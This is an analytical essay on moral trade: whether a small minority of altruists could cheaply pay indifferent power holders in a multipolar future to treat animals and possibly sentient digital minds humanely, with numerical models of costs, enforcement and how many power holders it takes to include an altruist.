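# Whether a few altruists could buy protection for animals and digital minds when power is divided

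## Who the unrepresented beings are and what moral trade means

Moral trade is an exchange between parties who disagree about what matters morally that leaves neither worse off by its own standards. Philosophers have discussed it under that name since 2015. Some think it could protect beings with no power of their own, namely animals and computer programs with feelings, if anyone ever builds such programs.

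In an invented example, a company runs a million copies of a program on its servers. Some people suspect that the copies are sentient (that it feels like something to be one) and that the company's cheap training method hurts them. The company's owner has no view on this and doesn't want to form one. A gentler method would cost the owner an extra $50,000 a year, and a stranger who worries about the programs offers $80,000 a year for the switch. If the owner accepts, the owner gains $30,000 a year and the stranger buys humane treatment for a million possible sufferers at eight cents each per year, without the two having to agree on whether the programs are sentient.

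How far bargains like this could go matters most in a multipolar world, where power is divided among many holders and none can dictate to the rest. A power holder is any person, group, state or AI system that controls a share of the world's resources and decides how to use it. If advanced AI leaves power divided in this way, animals and digital minds may hold none of it. Their treatment would then depend heavily on whether a few people who care about them could cheaply pay the many who don't to protect them.

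### Beings with nothing to sell

Animals and digital minds are unrepresented beings, meaning that others can harm them and they have no property, vote or bargaining power to prevent it. A digital mind is a computer system that has, or may have, experiences or interests that matter morally.

Poor or outvoted human groups are badly placed too, but they have something to bargain with. Workers can withhold their labour, and a minority in parliament can trade its votes. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose paper *Moral Trade* (2015) gave the subject its name, describes a small single-issue party that holds the balance of power and backs the government's bills in return for the one policy it cares about. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought (a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill credit much of the historical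 progress against discrimination and cruelty to the victims themselves, who argued, protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens, of which humans slaughter some 200 million a day, can do none of this, and although they can peck, they cannot offer to stop in return for more space.

Digital minds could be in an even worse position. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that designers could build them never to complain, and to willingly, even happily, do work that might be bad for them. There could also be very many of them. Shulman and Bostrom note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and that a mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. If firms deleted old digital minds whenever a better version came out, as they now do with software, enormous numbers of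 them could have short lives.

Some AI systems might be able to bargain for themselves. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article on the news site Transformer, that an AI doesn't need inner experience to do this, only the ability to act as a party to a deal. An AI system that could hold resources and keep its side of a bargain would count as a power holder, so the problem of protecting unrepresented beings concerns the AI systems that cannot do this.

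Pure bargaining gives such beings no weight of their own, so a hen's suffering affects the settlement only if someone with power cares about it. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, accepts with some regret that bargains give those with more power more of what they want. Shulman and Bostrom raise the same worry about moral theories that weigh everyone's interests by what they could extract in a negotiation.

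Nobody has proved or disproved that any AI system is conscious. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that a suitably designed AI could be, and in 2020 they said only that digital minds might already exist "to a very limited extent". The question for digital minds is therefore conditional: if they exist, and if their owners would otherwise mistreat them, could a minority pay for better treatment? The first condition is much easier to grant for chickens, which do seem to feel pain and fear. A buyer doesn't need to be certain that a program suffers before paying to protect it. Someone who would pay a dollar a year to spare a program that definitely suffers has reason to pay ten cents a year if they think the chance that it suffers is one in ten, and that still covers the eight cents in the case above.

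### Victoria and Paul

Ord's own example involves two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of what animals go through in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to help people in poor countries. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat mostly because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty for as long as Paul keeps to a vegetarian diet. Either can end the agreement at any time, and once a year they discuss how it is going.

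Paul makes a small sacrifice, and several hundred dollars a year go to the poor in return. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to such causes and would not have given 1 percent for their sake alone. But she has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering at a modest price.

Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This excludes two charities swapping a car for a website redesign, even if both directors think the swap makes the world better, because it arises from what each charity needs and would work just as well if the directors agreed about everything. Ord calls a moral trade pure when both sides judge the result morally better, as Victoria and Paul do, and mixed otherwise. If Victoria instead paid a stranger who was half inclined to give up meat to do so, the trade would be mixed, as is the offer to the company's owner.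 Most purchases of protection would also be mixed, with a moral gain for the buyer and money for the seller.

Economists would class moral trade simply as trade, since they already count moral preferences as preferences. In practice, it differs from ordinary trade in who benefits. When two children swap packed lunches, each gets the lunch they bargained for. When Victoria pays a stranger to be vegetarian, the benefit goes to animals that took no part in the deal and cannot report whether the stranger kept to it.

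Unlike persuasion, moral trade leaves Paul's opinion of animals unchanged. This spares Victoria the work of changing his mind, but it also means that the protection lasts only as long as the deal does. Ord allows that the habit of keeping a deal may change someone's views, citing Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons.

Compromise and trade overlap, and Tomasik uses the two words almost interchangeably, but his main example shows a difference. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitat to end that suffering. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning outright control of the future. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. If they instead agree to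 remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, they could start with those the ecologists value least (insects, say, where the larger animals don't depend on them) and keep some of everything for diversity. Tomasik guesses that both sides might rate this outcome at about 60, and they would have it for certain. Each side gives up part of a claim it cares about, whereas the owner in the server case gives up no such claim, because training the programs gently is only an expense, which the stranger covers.

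### The baseline, and whether to believe it

Every trade has a baseline, which is what each party would have done if trade had been impossible. Ord plots each available option on a graph by how good it is on each party's moral view. One of these options is the default, in which they do not trade. The parties could freely agree only to options that score higher than the default on both views.

Once a deal is under way, nobody can observe the default. Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust the parties need. They have to trust that the other side is doing what it promised, which they can support with receipts, inspections, or money in escrow that a cheat would forfeit. They also need what he calls counterfactual trust, that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Paul might have been about to give up meat, and may not know himself whether he would have. Ord thinks contract law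 can't help with this, and better technology may not help much either. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would solve the problem of broken promises, but a contract cannot establish what a company would have done with its servers if no buyer had turned up. The parties also need to know the default to tell an offer from a threat.

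### Four kinds of power holder

What a buyer can achieve depends on the seller. Forethought's April 2026 essay *The value of moral diversity* sorts power holders into types, two of which closely fit the server case.

The author's "bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. They are an extreme sort of altruist. In the sense needed here, an altruist is any power holder willing to spend resources on the good treatment of unrepresented beings, and the stranger with $80,000 qualifies. "Easygoers" want a pleasant future close to home and don't much mind what happens in distant galaxies. They resemble the indifferent holder, who neither wants unrepresented beings to suffer nor will pay to prevent it. Paul is one where animals are concerned. (Where the poor are concerned he is an altruist; the labels describe a person's attitude to one group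 of beings, so the same person can carry several.)

Whether altruists could buy protection depends a good deal on how common indifference to suffering is. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* starts from the premise that humans are "generally not evil, just lazy", so suffering persists mainly where it saves somebody effort. Farming fits this premise reasonably well. The roughly ten billion land animals that Americans kill for food every year suffer because cheap meat is convenient, and hardly anyone wants the suffering for its own sake. But the premise is a generalisation about present-day people, and it may not hold for every AI system or government that ends up with power.

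An opposed holder wants the mistreatment itself or objects to the remedy. A sadist is one example, and a more respectable one is Tomasik's deep ecologist, who thinks painful killing is part of what makes nature worth respecting and would consider a painless forest ruined. Rivals, the last kind, wish nobody harm but want the same resources as the altruist for an incompatible purpose. One of Forethought's examples is a person who wants space full of copies of themselves. A rival and an altruist would bid against each other for an empty galaxy, even though no one in it is suffering.

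Many people with different aims are not rivals in this sense. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two sets of values resource-compatible when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, a society of blissful, wise people could satisfy both someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom.

### What a seller will take, and how much anyone wants

A seller's reservation price is the lowest payment the seller would accept. For the owner of the servers, it is $50,000 a year, because a smaller payment wouldn't cover the cost of the gentler method. Suppose the stranger would pay up to $120,000. Any price between those figures leaves both better off, with a total gain of $70,000 to divide. At $80,000, the owner gains $30,000 and the stranger $40,000. At $115,000, the owner gets nearly all of the gain. If the stranger could afford only $40,000, there would be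 no deal, however much the programs suffered.

Preferences also differ in how quickly they are satisfied. Most people want a first house far more than a fifth. With a linear preference, each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor use an example of this kind in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). Someone owns a distant galaxy and can fill it with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations. They value both, but they value a given amount of simulation a thousand times as much as the same amount of civilisation. If both preferences are linear, they will fill the whole galaxy with simulations, and would do the same with a second, because they value the billionth copy as much as the first. If their desire for copies wore off as the number grew, civilisations would eventually become the better use of the remaining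 space.

A buyer can get the last part of a fortune for little from an owner whose wants are nearly met, but an owner with linear preferences will ask as much for the last part as for the first. Tomasik also considers agents with increasing returns, which he thinks are rare. If such an agent values a happy brain by the square of its size, then half of all the matter M in the reachable universe is worth M²/4 to it, while a coin flip for all of it is worth M²/2 on average, so the agent would rather gamble than share.

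### How the idea developed

In 2008, Ord suggested something like moral trade, in which charities on opposite sides of the gun and abortion debates would cancel out part of their budgets and give the money to a cause both approve of. Tomasik quotes the proposal and wonders why nobody had taken it up. He thinks overconfidence may be one reason, since each side may believe its own dollar does more than the other's.

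Two pieces from 2013 extended the discussion to the long-run future. In *Why might the future be good?*, a blog post from February, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered two ways this might happen. People who want good lives for themselves might bargain their way to a good world, or altruists might use whatever influence they have to make the world good. Christiano put more weight on the altruists. He suspected that they would account for most of the future's value even with 1 percent of the resources, since self-interest gives people little reason to create large, happy populations. But his altruists do good mainly with their own share, and he says little about paying others to behave differently. A later reply, *Should we expect the future to be good*, doubts that people with such values would make the future go well even if they gained outsized influence. In his July 2013 essay,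 Tomasik considered factions racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and urged people who want to reduce suffering to make the first cooperative offer.

Ord's 2015 paper in the journal *Ethics* defined moral trade and described some of its economics. He was struck by how little moral trade there was. He doubted that its gains could match those of ordinary trade, but thought they might be large.

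The link to digital minds came later, in August 2025, when Moorhouse and MacAskill wrote that even if most people cared little about the welfare of digital beings, the minority who did could bargain for large improvements, provided these were cheap enough. Three more Forethought essays followed in early 2026. In February, MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor wrote about moral public goods, meaning outcomes that many people value for moral reasons whoever pays for them. They trace the idea to the economist Milton Friedman. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published in March, is about deals that work only while both sides are still unsure how the future will turn out, and so must be made early. *The value of moral diversity*, published in April, addresses how many people must share power before one of them is likely to be an altruist.

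## The argument that a few altruists can buy protection cheaply

The claim that a caring minority could bargain for better treatment of digital minds takes up one sentence of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, and Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no figures to it. Spelled out, and widened to take in animals, the argument has five premises:

1. At least one altruist holds resources.
2. Most other power holders are indifferent to unrepresented beings.
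3. Treating those beings well costs each indifferent holder little.
4. Holders can make deals about treatment and will keep them.
5. The price of a deal stays near what good treatment costs the seller.

If all five are true, most unrepresented beings end up well treated, even though hardly anyone with power cares about them.

### A world of 1,000 holders

Suppose that 1,000 power holders have 100 units of resources each. One is an altruist and the other 999 are indifferent. Each runs farms or servers where beings may suffer, and humane treatment would cost each holder 0.01 percent of its budget, or 0.01 units. The altruist adopts humane methods and offers every other holder slightly more than 0.01 units to do the same. The total cost to the altruist is about 10 units, a tenth of its wealth. If it had reformed only its own farms and servers, it would have reached one being in a thousand.

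The same calculation works for other numbers. Let W be all the resources in the world, s the share that altruists own, and c the fraction of a budget that humane treatment uses up. Humane treatment costs cW in total and the altruists have sW, so they can afford it whenever c is smaller than s. Here c is 0.0001 and s is 0.001, so the altruist could pay the bill ten times over. The total is the same whether the other resources belong to 999 holders or to nine.

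If no altruist holds power, nobody makes the offer, even if the others would accept it. Whether a world includes such an altruist depends largely on how many people share power. Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind a minority that holds at least about a millionth of all power. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays, that a millionth of today's population is around 8,000 people.

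Because the other holders are indifferent, they would ask only for enough to cover their expenses. A farmer who doesn't care how hens are treated loses only 0.01 units by treating them well, so 0.01 units is enough compensation. A holder who valued the cruelty itself would also want something for giving it up, and might refuse any sum. If 100 of the 999 other holders refused, about a tenth of the beings would go on suffering. The conclusion would still hold, since it claims only that most of the beings could be protected.

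Either a high cost of humane treatment or a high asking price could make the plan unaffordable. If humane treatment took 0.2 percent of every budget, the bill would be twice the altruist's fortune. If it took only 0.01 percent but every seller demanded ten times that, the deals would cost nearly everything the altruist owns. And if sellers can safely break their promises, they can take the 10 units and change nothing.

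### A coin collector and two utopias

Moorhouse and MacAskill introduce moral trade with the example of a multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin bearing a portrait of Julius Caesar. Some of the coins are in museums, and some private owners won't sell for sentimental reasons. But the collector might still get most of them with a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. An altruist with 100 units in a world of 100,000 is in much the same position and should expect to get most of what it wants, though a few owners will refuse every offer.

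The comparison fails after the sale because the collector takes the coins home, while an altruist who pays for humane treatment leaves the hens with the farmer and has to rely on the farmer to keep treating them well. The buyer avoids this problem by becoming the owner, as in two of the same essay's examples, buying a caged bird to set it free and buying a plot of Amazonian land to save it from clearing. Another of its examples, paying a retailer to discount alternatives to animal products, is closer to the kind of purchase the argument depends on, because it buys a change in how someone else runs a business.

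Moorhouse and MacAskill's largest example is about space. They suppose that most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and would be satisfied with a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing wherever it occurs. If the majority take the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach, each group gets nearly the best future it can imagine. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the utilitarians might achieve this by trade even if they were a much smaller group. MacAskill's summary of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a version in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies.

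In both versions the two sides gain because they want different places. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect other differences to support trade even among technologically advanced groups: some will want rocky planets and others beautiful regions, some will want things soon and others won't mind waiting, and some will accept risks that others would give up resources to avoid. They expect disagreement about what assets will be worth to motivate less trade than it does today, because investors with superintelligent advisers would disagree less often. MacAskill points out that most of this bargaining would happen before anyone had reached the galaxies in question, so the parties would be trading claims and options on resources there.

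Two groups can both be satisfied without dividing up galaxies if their values are resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can serve both. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the result a hybrid good. Humane treatment at 0.01 percent of a budget is close to an ideal case. A holder of 100 units who adopts it can still use 99.99 of them as planned, and the altruist no longer has any cruelty to object to on any of the 100. This works for almost any plan that doesn't include the cruelty.

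Similar values are not always compatible, though. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's and Bob's values seem closer, yet each probably has more to gain by trading with Claudia. She might let Annie have the temples in return for the forests, but a single act can't worship both Annie's god and Bob's. An altruist who wants to fill a galaxy with happy minds of one kind may therefore find it harder to trade with someone who wants happy minds of another kind than with someone who wants a shipping business.

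### What wealth does to the price

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people who run a society with advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Some argue that this would make them generous, because people soon run out of things they want for themselves but can spend much more on doing good. Someone rich enough would then spend most of their money on others, even if they cared about them only a little.

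They don't put much weight on this argument, partly because of how billionaires behave now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of that income. Future technology may also give the rich more to buy for themselves, such as copies of themselves, shrines, or galaxies to collect. But good treatment in the example costs a six-hundredth of that 6 percent, so a small part of ordinary giving would cover it if it went to the right beings.

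An altruist can compensate holders who remain indifferent with fewer resources if their wants have diminishing returns and it offers something they still want. Suppose each holder's 100 units consist of 10 near home and 90 in distant galaxies. A typical indifferent holder would enjoy an eleventh nearby unit but has almost no use for the ninetieth distant one, and would swap 20 distant units for one nearby. The altruist values near and far equally because it can help beings anywhere. If humane treatment uses up 0.01 distant units from each holder, 0.0005 nearby units would make up for each loss. The altruist can then compensate all the holders with a total of half a nearby unit, and has 99.5 units left instead of 90.

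A holder with linear preferences, such as someone who wants as many copies of themselves as possible and doesn't mind where they are, would trade distant units for nearby ones only at one to one. Securing humane treatment would again take 10 units, which the altruist could still provide. The change hurts an altruist who wants the galaxies themselves much more. It could have traded 10 nearby units for 200 distant ones at 20 to one, but at one to one it gets only 10.

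Moorhouse and MacAskill are pessimistic about gains from trade if most powerful groups have linear preferences and care about the far future as much as the present. They think this could happen because careful reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might lead more people to such views, or because very rich people might have already satisfied all their other wants. The timing of a bargain therefore matters. People who still lack ordinary comforts might settle for those in a general agreement made today, but once rich, they would want ever more of whatever they value linearly.

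### Whether the deals would hold

Ord expects trust to be the main practical obstacle. A buyer needs to trust both that the seller is keeping its promise (which he calls factual trust) and that the seller wouldn't have behaved well anyway (counterfactual trust).

Factual trust is easy to establish when someone buys fruit from a neighbour, because both can see what they are getting and the deal is over in a minute. It is harder with humane treatment, which goes on for years out of the buyer's sight. Ord compares a single deal of this kind to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. If the two sides can check on each other from time to time and call the deal off, and neither knows when it would otherwise end, both can do better by being honest. In the example, the altruist could pay in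 yearly instalments and stop if an inspector found cruelty.

Requiring sellers to put down a deposit, which they lose if caught cheating, would make these deals easier to enforce. Ord notes that a court won't force an actor who breaks a contract to make the film, but the actor risks losing money. Suppose each seller saves 0.01 units a year by cheating, and inspectors visit ten of the 999 sellers each year, chosen at random, and always detect cheating when they visit. A cheating seller then has about a 1 in 100 chance of being caught in any year, so with a deposit of a little over 1 unit, cheating would lose the seller money on average. If a visit costs 0.05 units, the inspections cost half a unit a year. Visiting every seller would cost about 50 units, five times as much as the humane treatment itself. A deal can therefore be expensive even when the treatment is cheap, though cheap treatment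 also means that sellers gain little by cheating.

The altruist may be the less reliable party. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, people should break a deal when nobody can enforce it and their reputation won't suffer. An altruist who reasons this way and has promised to pay at the end of the year might decide then that, since the hens have already had their good year, the money could do more good elsewhere. A seller who foresees this will want payment in advance. Ord suggests that people with rigid rules against lying and promise-breaking could make better trading partners.

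All these remedies require someone who can hold the deposit and hand it over when a seller cheats. Courts can do this within a country, but in a multipolar world, a state or a powerful AI system might ignore their rulings.

Forethought replies that advanced AI could do the enforcing. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a government could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to make a constitution permanent. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, give the AGI power over the police and military machines, and store copies of the AGI in several places. Later it could reload the original to check that newer versions hadn't drifted. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and law-enforcement AIs would obey the treaty.

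This is still a conjecture, and it assumes that engineers can reliably give an AGI the goal they intend, that they will learn to read a system's aims from its internal workings, and that rival powers will let each other inspect their systems. MacAskill claims only that future advances in reading such systems would make treaties of this kind "possible in principle at least". An enforcer would also need a way to test whether treatment is humane. An AI inspector could measure the space each hen has, but there is not yet an accepted way to tell whether a training method hurts a program.

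Deals made before such enforcers exist are even less secure. According to Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, courts in common-law countries typically won't enforce contracts over future income, which many early deals would be if future wealth arrives as a windfall. The author suggests alternatives, including private AI arbitration and public commitments by institutions to honour small deals. A reader replied that stronger parties have often broken deals they made earlier. An indifferent holder could do the same if it became much more powerful after selling its promise.

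Some trades might fail even with perfect enforcement. MacAskill gives the example of a person who agrees that carbon offsets make the world better but thinks it wrong to buy them. An altruist could feel the same about paying a farmer to stop being cruel.

Enforcement doesn't supply counterfactual trust. Ord observes that ordinary shoppers hardly need to think about this kind of trust, since a greengrocer would almost never have given them the vegetables for nothing. He thinks the problem is smallest when a deal covers a short period, such as a year, and when the parties are friends or have a known character. The problem is harder for protection that has to last, because a buyer can reasonably guess what a farm would have done next year but not what it would have done in thirty years.

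Paying sellers who would have switched to humane methods anyway wastes the altruist's money but leaves the beings protected. If half of the 999 sellers would have switched anyway, the altruist still pays about 10 units in total, but that comes to about 0.02 units for each seller whose behaviour it changed, instead of 0.01. If nine in ten would have switched, the figure is about 0.1 units. The beings could lose protection, however, if the altruist decides that it is being fooled and stops paying the sellers who did need the money.

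### Preventing mistreatment and filling space with good lives

Forethought's writers often discuss trade as a way to reach the best possible future, in which flourishing lives fill as much of space as possible. Someone who wants to prevent mistreatment has a smaller aim and loses nothing if a galaxy stays empty, which would be a huge loss to an altruist who wants it filled.

Moorhouse makes a similar distinction in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where he answers readers' questions about the essays. He describes a person who wants their own part of the universe to go as they like and the rest to be free of anything morally repugnant. Such a person can expect other people's values to guide almost all of the future and still be confident that it will be great, since trade might remove the repugnant parts. Moorhouse thinks the essays make this attitude harder to hold than it first seems,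 but not hopeless.

Altruists who pursue the larger aim face rivals who want the same space for something else. *The value of moral diversity* gives a simple model in which space is auctioned after an explosion in AI capability. Indifferent holders drive up prices in and near the Milky Way and ignore the rest, so the altruists and rivals divide the distant galaxies between them. If everyone has equal wealth, B altruists and R rivals bid for the distant resources, and the altruists get B/(B + R) of them. In the model, this fraction is also the share of all possible value that the future achieves.

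Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that if one person in N is an altruist, altruists make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. With one altruist among the 1,000 holders, that would be about one in 100 of the holders with such preferences. So suppose that 99 of the other 999 holders are rivals and 900 are indifferent. The altruist can win only 1 percent of distant space. But it can still buy humane treatment from everyone for about 10 units, as long as the rivals, who don't want anyone harmed, also sell at cost. This leaves it 90 units for the auction, and its share of distant space falls from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent.

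Forethought's more pessimistic figures are mostly about the larger aim. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. A future could be worth that little because most of space stays empty, even if nobody is mistreated, or because it contains a great deal of cruelty, so the figure is of little use to someone who mainly wants to prevent mistreatment. MacAskill is optimistic about trade, but he sets aside s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and calls that exclusion "a big caveat".

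Protecting beings from mistreatment competes for an altruist's money with the larger aim of filling space with flourishing lives, and the altruist might choose the larger aim. Each unit spent on humane treatment changes conditions across 10,000 units of other people's resources, whereas a unit spent on space fills one unit with flourishing lives. If beings who can suffer occupy all 10,000 of those units, protection is the better use of the money unless a unit of flourishing is worth more than 10,000 times as much as sparing the beings on a unit from mistreatment. If they occupy only 1 percent of those units, the threshold drops to 100 times.

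Some altruists may value flourishing so highly that they would rather spend money creating it than protecting beings from suffering. *The value of moral diversity* assumes that the best minds anyone could design would have far more value than human-like ones. Others would give more weight to suffering. MacAskill estimates, in draft work, that someone unsure which moral theory is right should give suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. The first premise therefore requires more than a powerful person who wants to do good. At least one altruist must care enough about beings on other people's farms and servers to spend a tenth of a fortune on them when the same money could buy part of outer space.

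## How many power holders it takes to include an altruist

If very few people hold power, there may be nobody among them who cares about animals or digital minds, and then nobody makes an offer. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is an altruist of the kind the argument needs, and that power holders are as varied as people picked at random. Each holder then has a 99.99 percent chance of not being an altruist. The chance that none of ten holders is one is 0.9999 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 99.9 percent. More generally, if p is the proportion of altruists in the population, the chance of finding at least one among N holders is

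1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that any one power holder is an altruist, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of including at least one altruist is about 0.1 percent with 10 holders, 63 percent with 10,000 and 99.995 percent with 100,000. More generally, when altruists are rare, 1/p holders give a 63 percent chance of including one, and 3/p holders give a 95 percent chance. Increasing the number of holders from 10 to 30,000 therefore raises the chance from 0.1 to 95 percent, but a further increase from 100,000 to eight billion hardly changes it.

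The number of holders depends on how power becomes concentrated, if it does. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers several routes. In an AI-assisted coup, a small group from AI companies, governments or both might take permanent control. If machines replaced human labour, wealth would flow to people who own capital, which is much less equally spread than the ability to work. One country might also come to dominate the rest, leaving power with its citizens or its rulers. In Forethought's *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), Stefan Torges thinks that control of powerful enough AI could let a single person take over. So N might be anywhere from one to many millions.

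### Why the altruists' share levels off

*The value of moral diversity* credits the auction model to MacAskill. In this model, easygoers ignore distant space, and B altruists bidding against R equally rich rivals get B/(B + R) of it.

Let q be the proportion of rivals in the population. A randomly chosen holder bids for distant space with probability p + q, so the chance that nobody bids is (1 − p − q)^N, and in that case the altruists get nothing. If anyone does bid, each bidder is an altruist with probability p/(p + q). On average, then, that is the fraction of bidders who are altruists, whether there are two of them or 2,000. Multiplying the two parts together gives the altruists' expected share:

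p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

Forethought's illustration sets both p and q at 1 in 10,000, which gives these results:

| Power holders | Chance of at least one altruist | Altruists' expected share of distant space |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

A small group of power holders probably includes no altruist, so each extra holder adds a chance of including one. Once there are many bidders, an extra altruist takes space from rivals and an extra rival takes space from altruists, and on average these effects cancel out. Adding more holders then only makes the result more predictable. With 10,000 holders, there is about one altruist and one rival, and the altruists often end up with everything or nothing. With a million, there are about 100 of each, and the altruists' share will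 usually be between 43 and 57 percent.

If rivals are more common than altruists, the altruists' expected share levels off at a lower figure and with fewer power holders. Rivals could be much more common if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right in guessing that altruists are only about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. About a tenth of everyone would then have such preferences, so if 1 in 10,000 people is an altruist, for every altruist there are 999 other people with linear preferences. If all 999 are rivals, the altruists' expected share levels off at 0.1 percent instead of 50 percent, with about 30 power holders.

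This is close to a worst case, because some of the 999 might want things compatible with what the altruist wants. *The value of moral diversity* suggests that the two rates might differ by a factor of up to about a thousand, so this case is also near the edge of its range. Once more than a tenth of holders are rivals, its author no longer expects much from a few devoted altruists and looks instead to projects that many holders who each care a little could fund together.

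### How rare altruists might be

Nobody has measured p. Forethought estimates it by multiplying three guesses about people alive today. It guesses that 0.1 to 50 percent are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing the most good as they see it, that 10 to 50 percent of those people would think their values through in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of that smaller group start from the right moral intuitions. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in a million, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 4.

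With ten holders, the chance of including an altruist is 94 percent at the top of this range and 0.001 percent at the bottom. Suppose p is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, so that a value between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is as likely as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The chance of including an altruist is then about 13 percent with ten holders, 31 percent with 100, 49 percent with 1,000, 68 percent with 10,000, 85 percent with 100,000 and 98 percent with a million. Each tenfold increase up to 100,000 adds about 18 percentage points, and increases beyond a million add almost nothing. Small groups are more likely to include an altruist here than when p was fixed at 1 in 10,000, because altruists might be common.

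Someone who buys protection doesn't have to meet all three of Forethought's conditions. The first is giving away most of one's resources, but an altruist who spends 1 percent on protecting animals and digital minds on other people's farms and servers can still do a lot. If one holder in 100 did this, together they would spend 0.01 percent of the world's wealth, the same as if one in 10,000 gave everything. But it would take only about 300 holders to have a 95 percent chance of including someone who gives 1 percent, compared with 30,000 for someone who gives everything. On the other hand, many people who give away most of what they have give it all to humans. The proportion of holders who would pay to protect animals or digital minds could therefore be higher or lower than Forethought's range for p.

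### Destroyers and the best number of holders

More holders also means more chances of including someone dangerous. *The value of moral diversity* adds a fourth type to the model, the destroyer, who makes the whole future worthless if even one is present. A destroyer might start a race into space that squanders most of what is there, perhaps out of a plain desire to expand as fast as possible. Or it might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would wipe out everything it reached. (A holder could also threaten to do this in order to extort concessions.)

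If d is the proportion of destroyers, the altruists' expected share becomes

p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N]

If altruists and rivals are each 1 in 10,000 and destroyers are 1 in a million, the share peaks at about 48 percent with around 27,000 holders. It falls to 45 percent with 100,000 holders and to 18 percent with a million. If destroyers are as common as altruists, the share peaks at only 19 percent, with about 5,500 holders. The Forethought essay offers "a wild guess" that the rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, and concludes that adding holders helps up to about 10,000 and does harm after that.

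The author thinks it fairly unlikely that one holder could do so much damage, because the others would probably see the danger coming. For instance, they could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. The author therefore gives destroyers less weight than the other parts of the analysis. Overall, the author estimates that the best number of holders for reaching a near-best future is about 10,000 to 1 million, but suspects that the true figure is higher, since the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it.

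On these figures, the people in power are almost as likely to include an altruist when a million rich people own nearly everything as when eight billion people share power. They are much less likely to include one when ten people run the world. The author concludes that preventing coups by small groups matters more than preventing slower, more diffuse concentration of power, such as growing wealth inequality.

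### When the altruist has to pay many sellers

In the auction, a lone altruist gets all of distant space, however small its fortune, because nobody else wants it. Protecting beings on other holders' territory costs more, since the altruist has to pay every holder. If each holder charges 0.01 percent of its budget, one altruist among 1,000 equally rich holders can protect all the beings for a tenth of its fortune. One among 10,000 would have to spend its entire fortune, and one among 100,000 could protect only a tenth of the beings.

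A larger group of power holders will usually include more altruists, but also more sellers. If 1 in 10,000 people are altruists, they will own about 0.01 percent of the wealth whether power is divided among 100,000 holders or eight billion. Adding holders makes it more likely that someone will pay, but it doesn't increase the average share of wealth that altruists can spend.

Whether extra holders help therefore depends on how p compares with c, the fraction of a budget that humane treatment uses up. If c is 0.001 percent, a tenth of the altruists' usual share, the outcome depends almost entirely on the number of holders. With 1,000 holders, there is only a 9.5 percent chance that anyone pays. With 100,000, at least one holder is almost certain to be an altruist, and a single altruist could just afford to protect everyone.

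Now suppose that c is 0.1 percent, ten times the altruists' usual share. With 1,000 holders, there is again a 9.5 percent chance of at least one altruist, who would have just enough to protect all the beings. With 100,000 holders, some protection is nearly certain, but the roughly ten altruists can together pay to protect only about a tenth of the beings. On average, about a tenth of the beings are protected in either case. When protection is this expensive, extra holders stop raising the average once there are about 1/c of them, which here is 1,000.

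### The objection about variance

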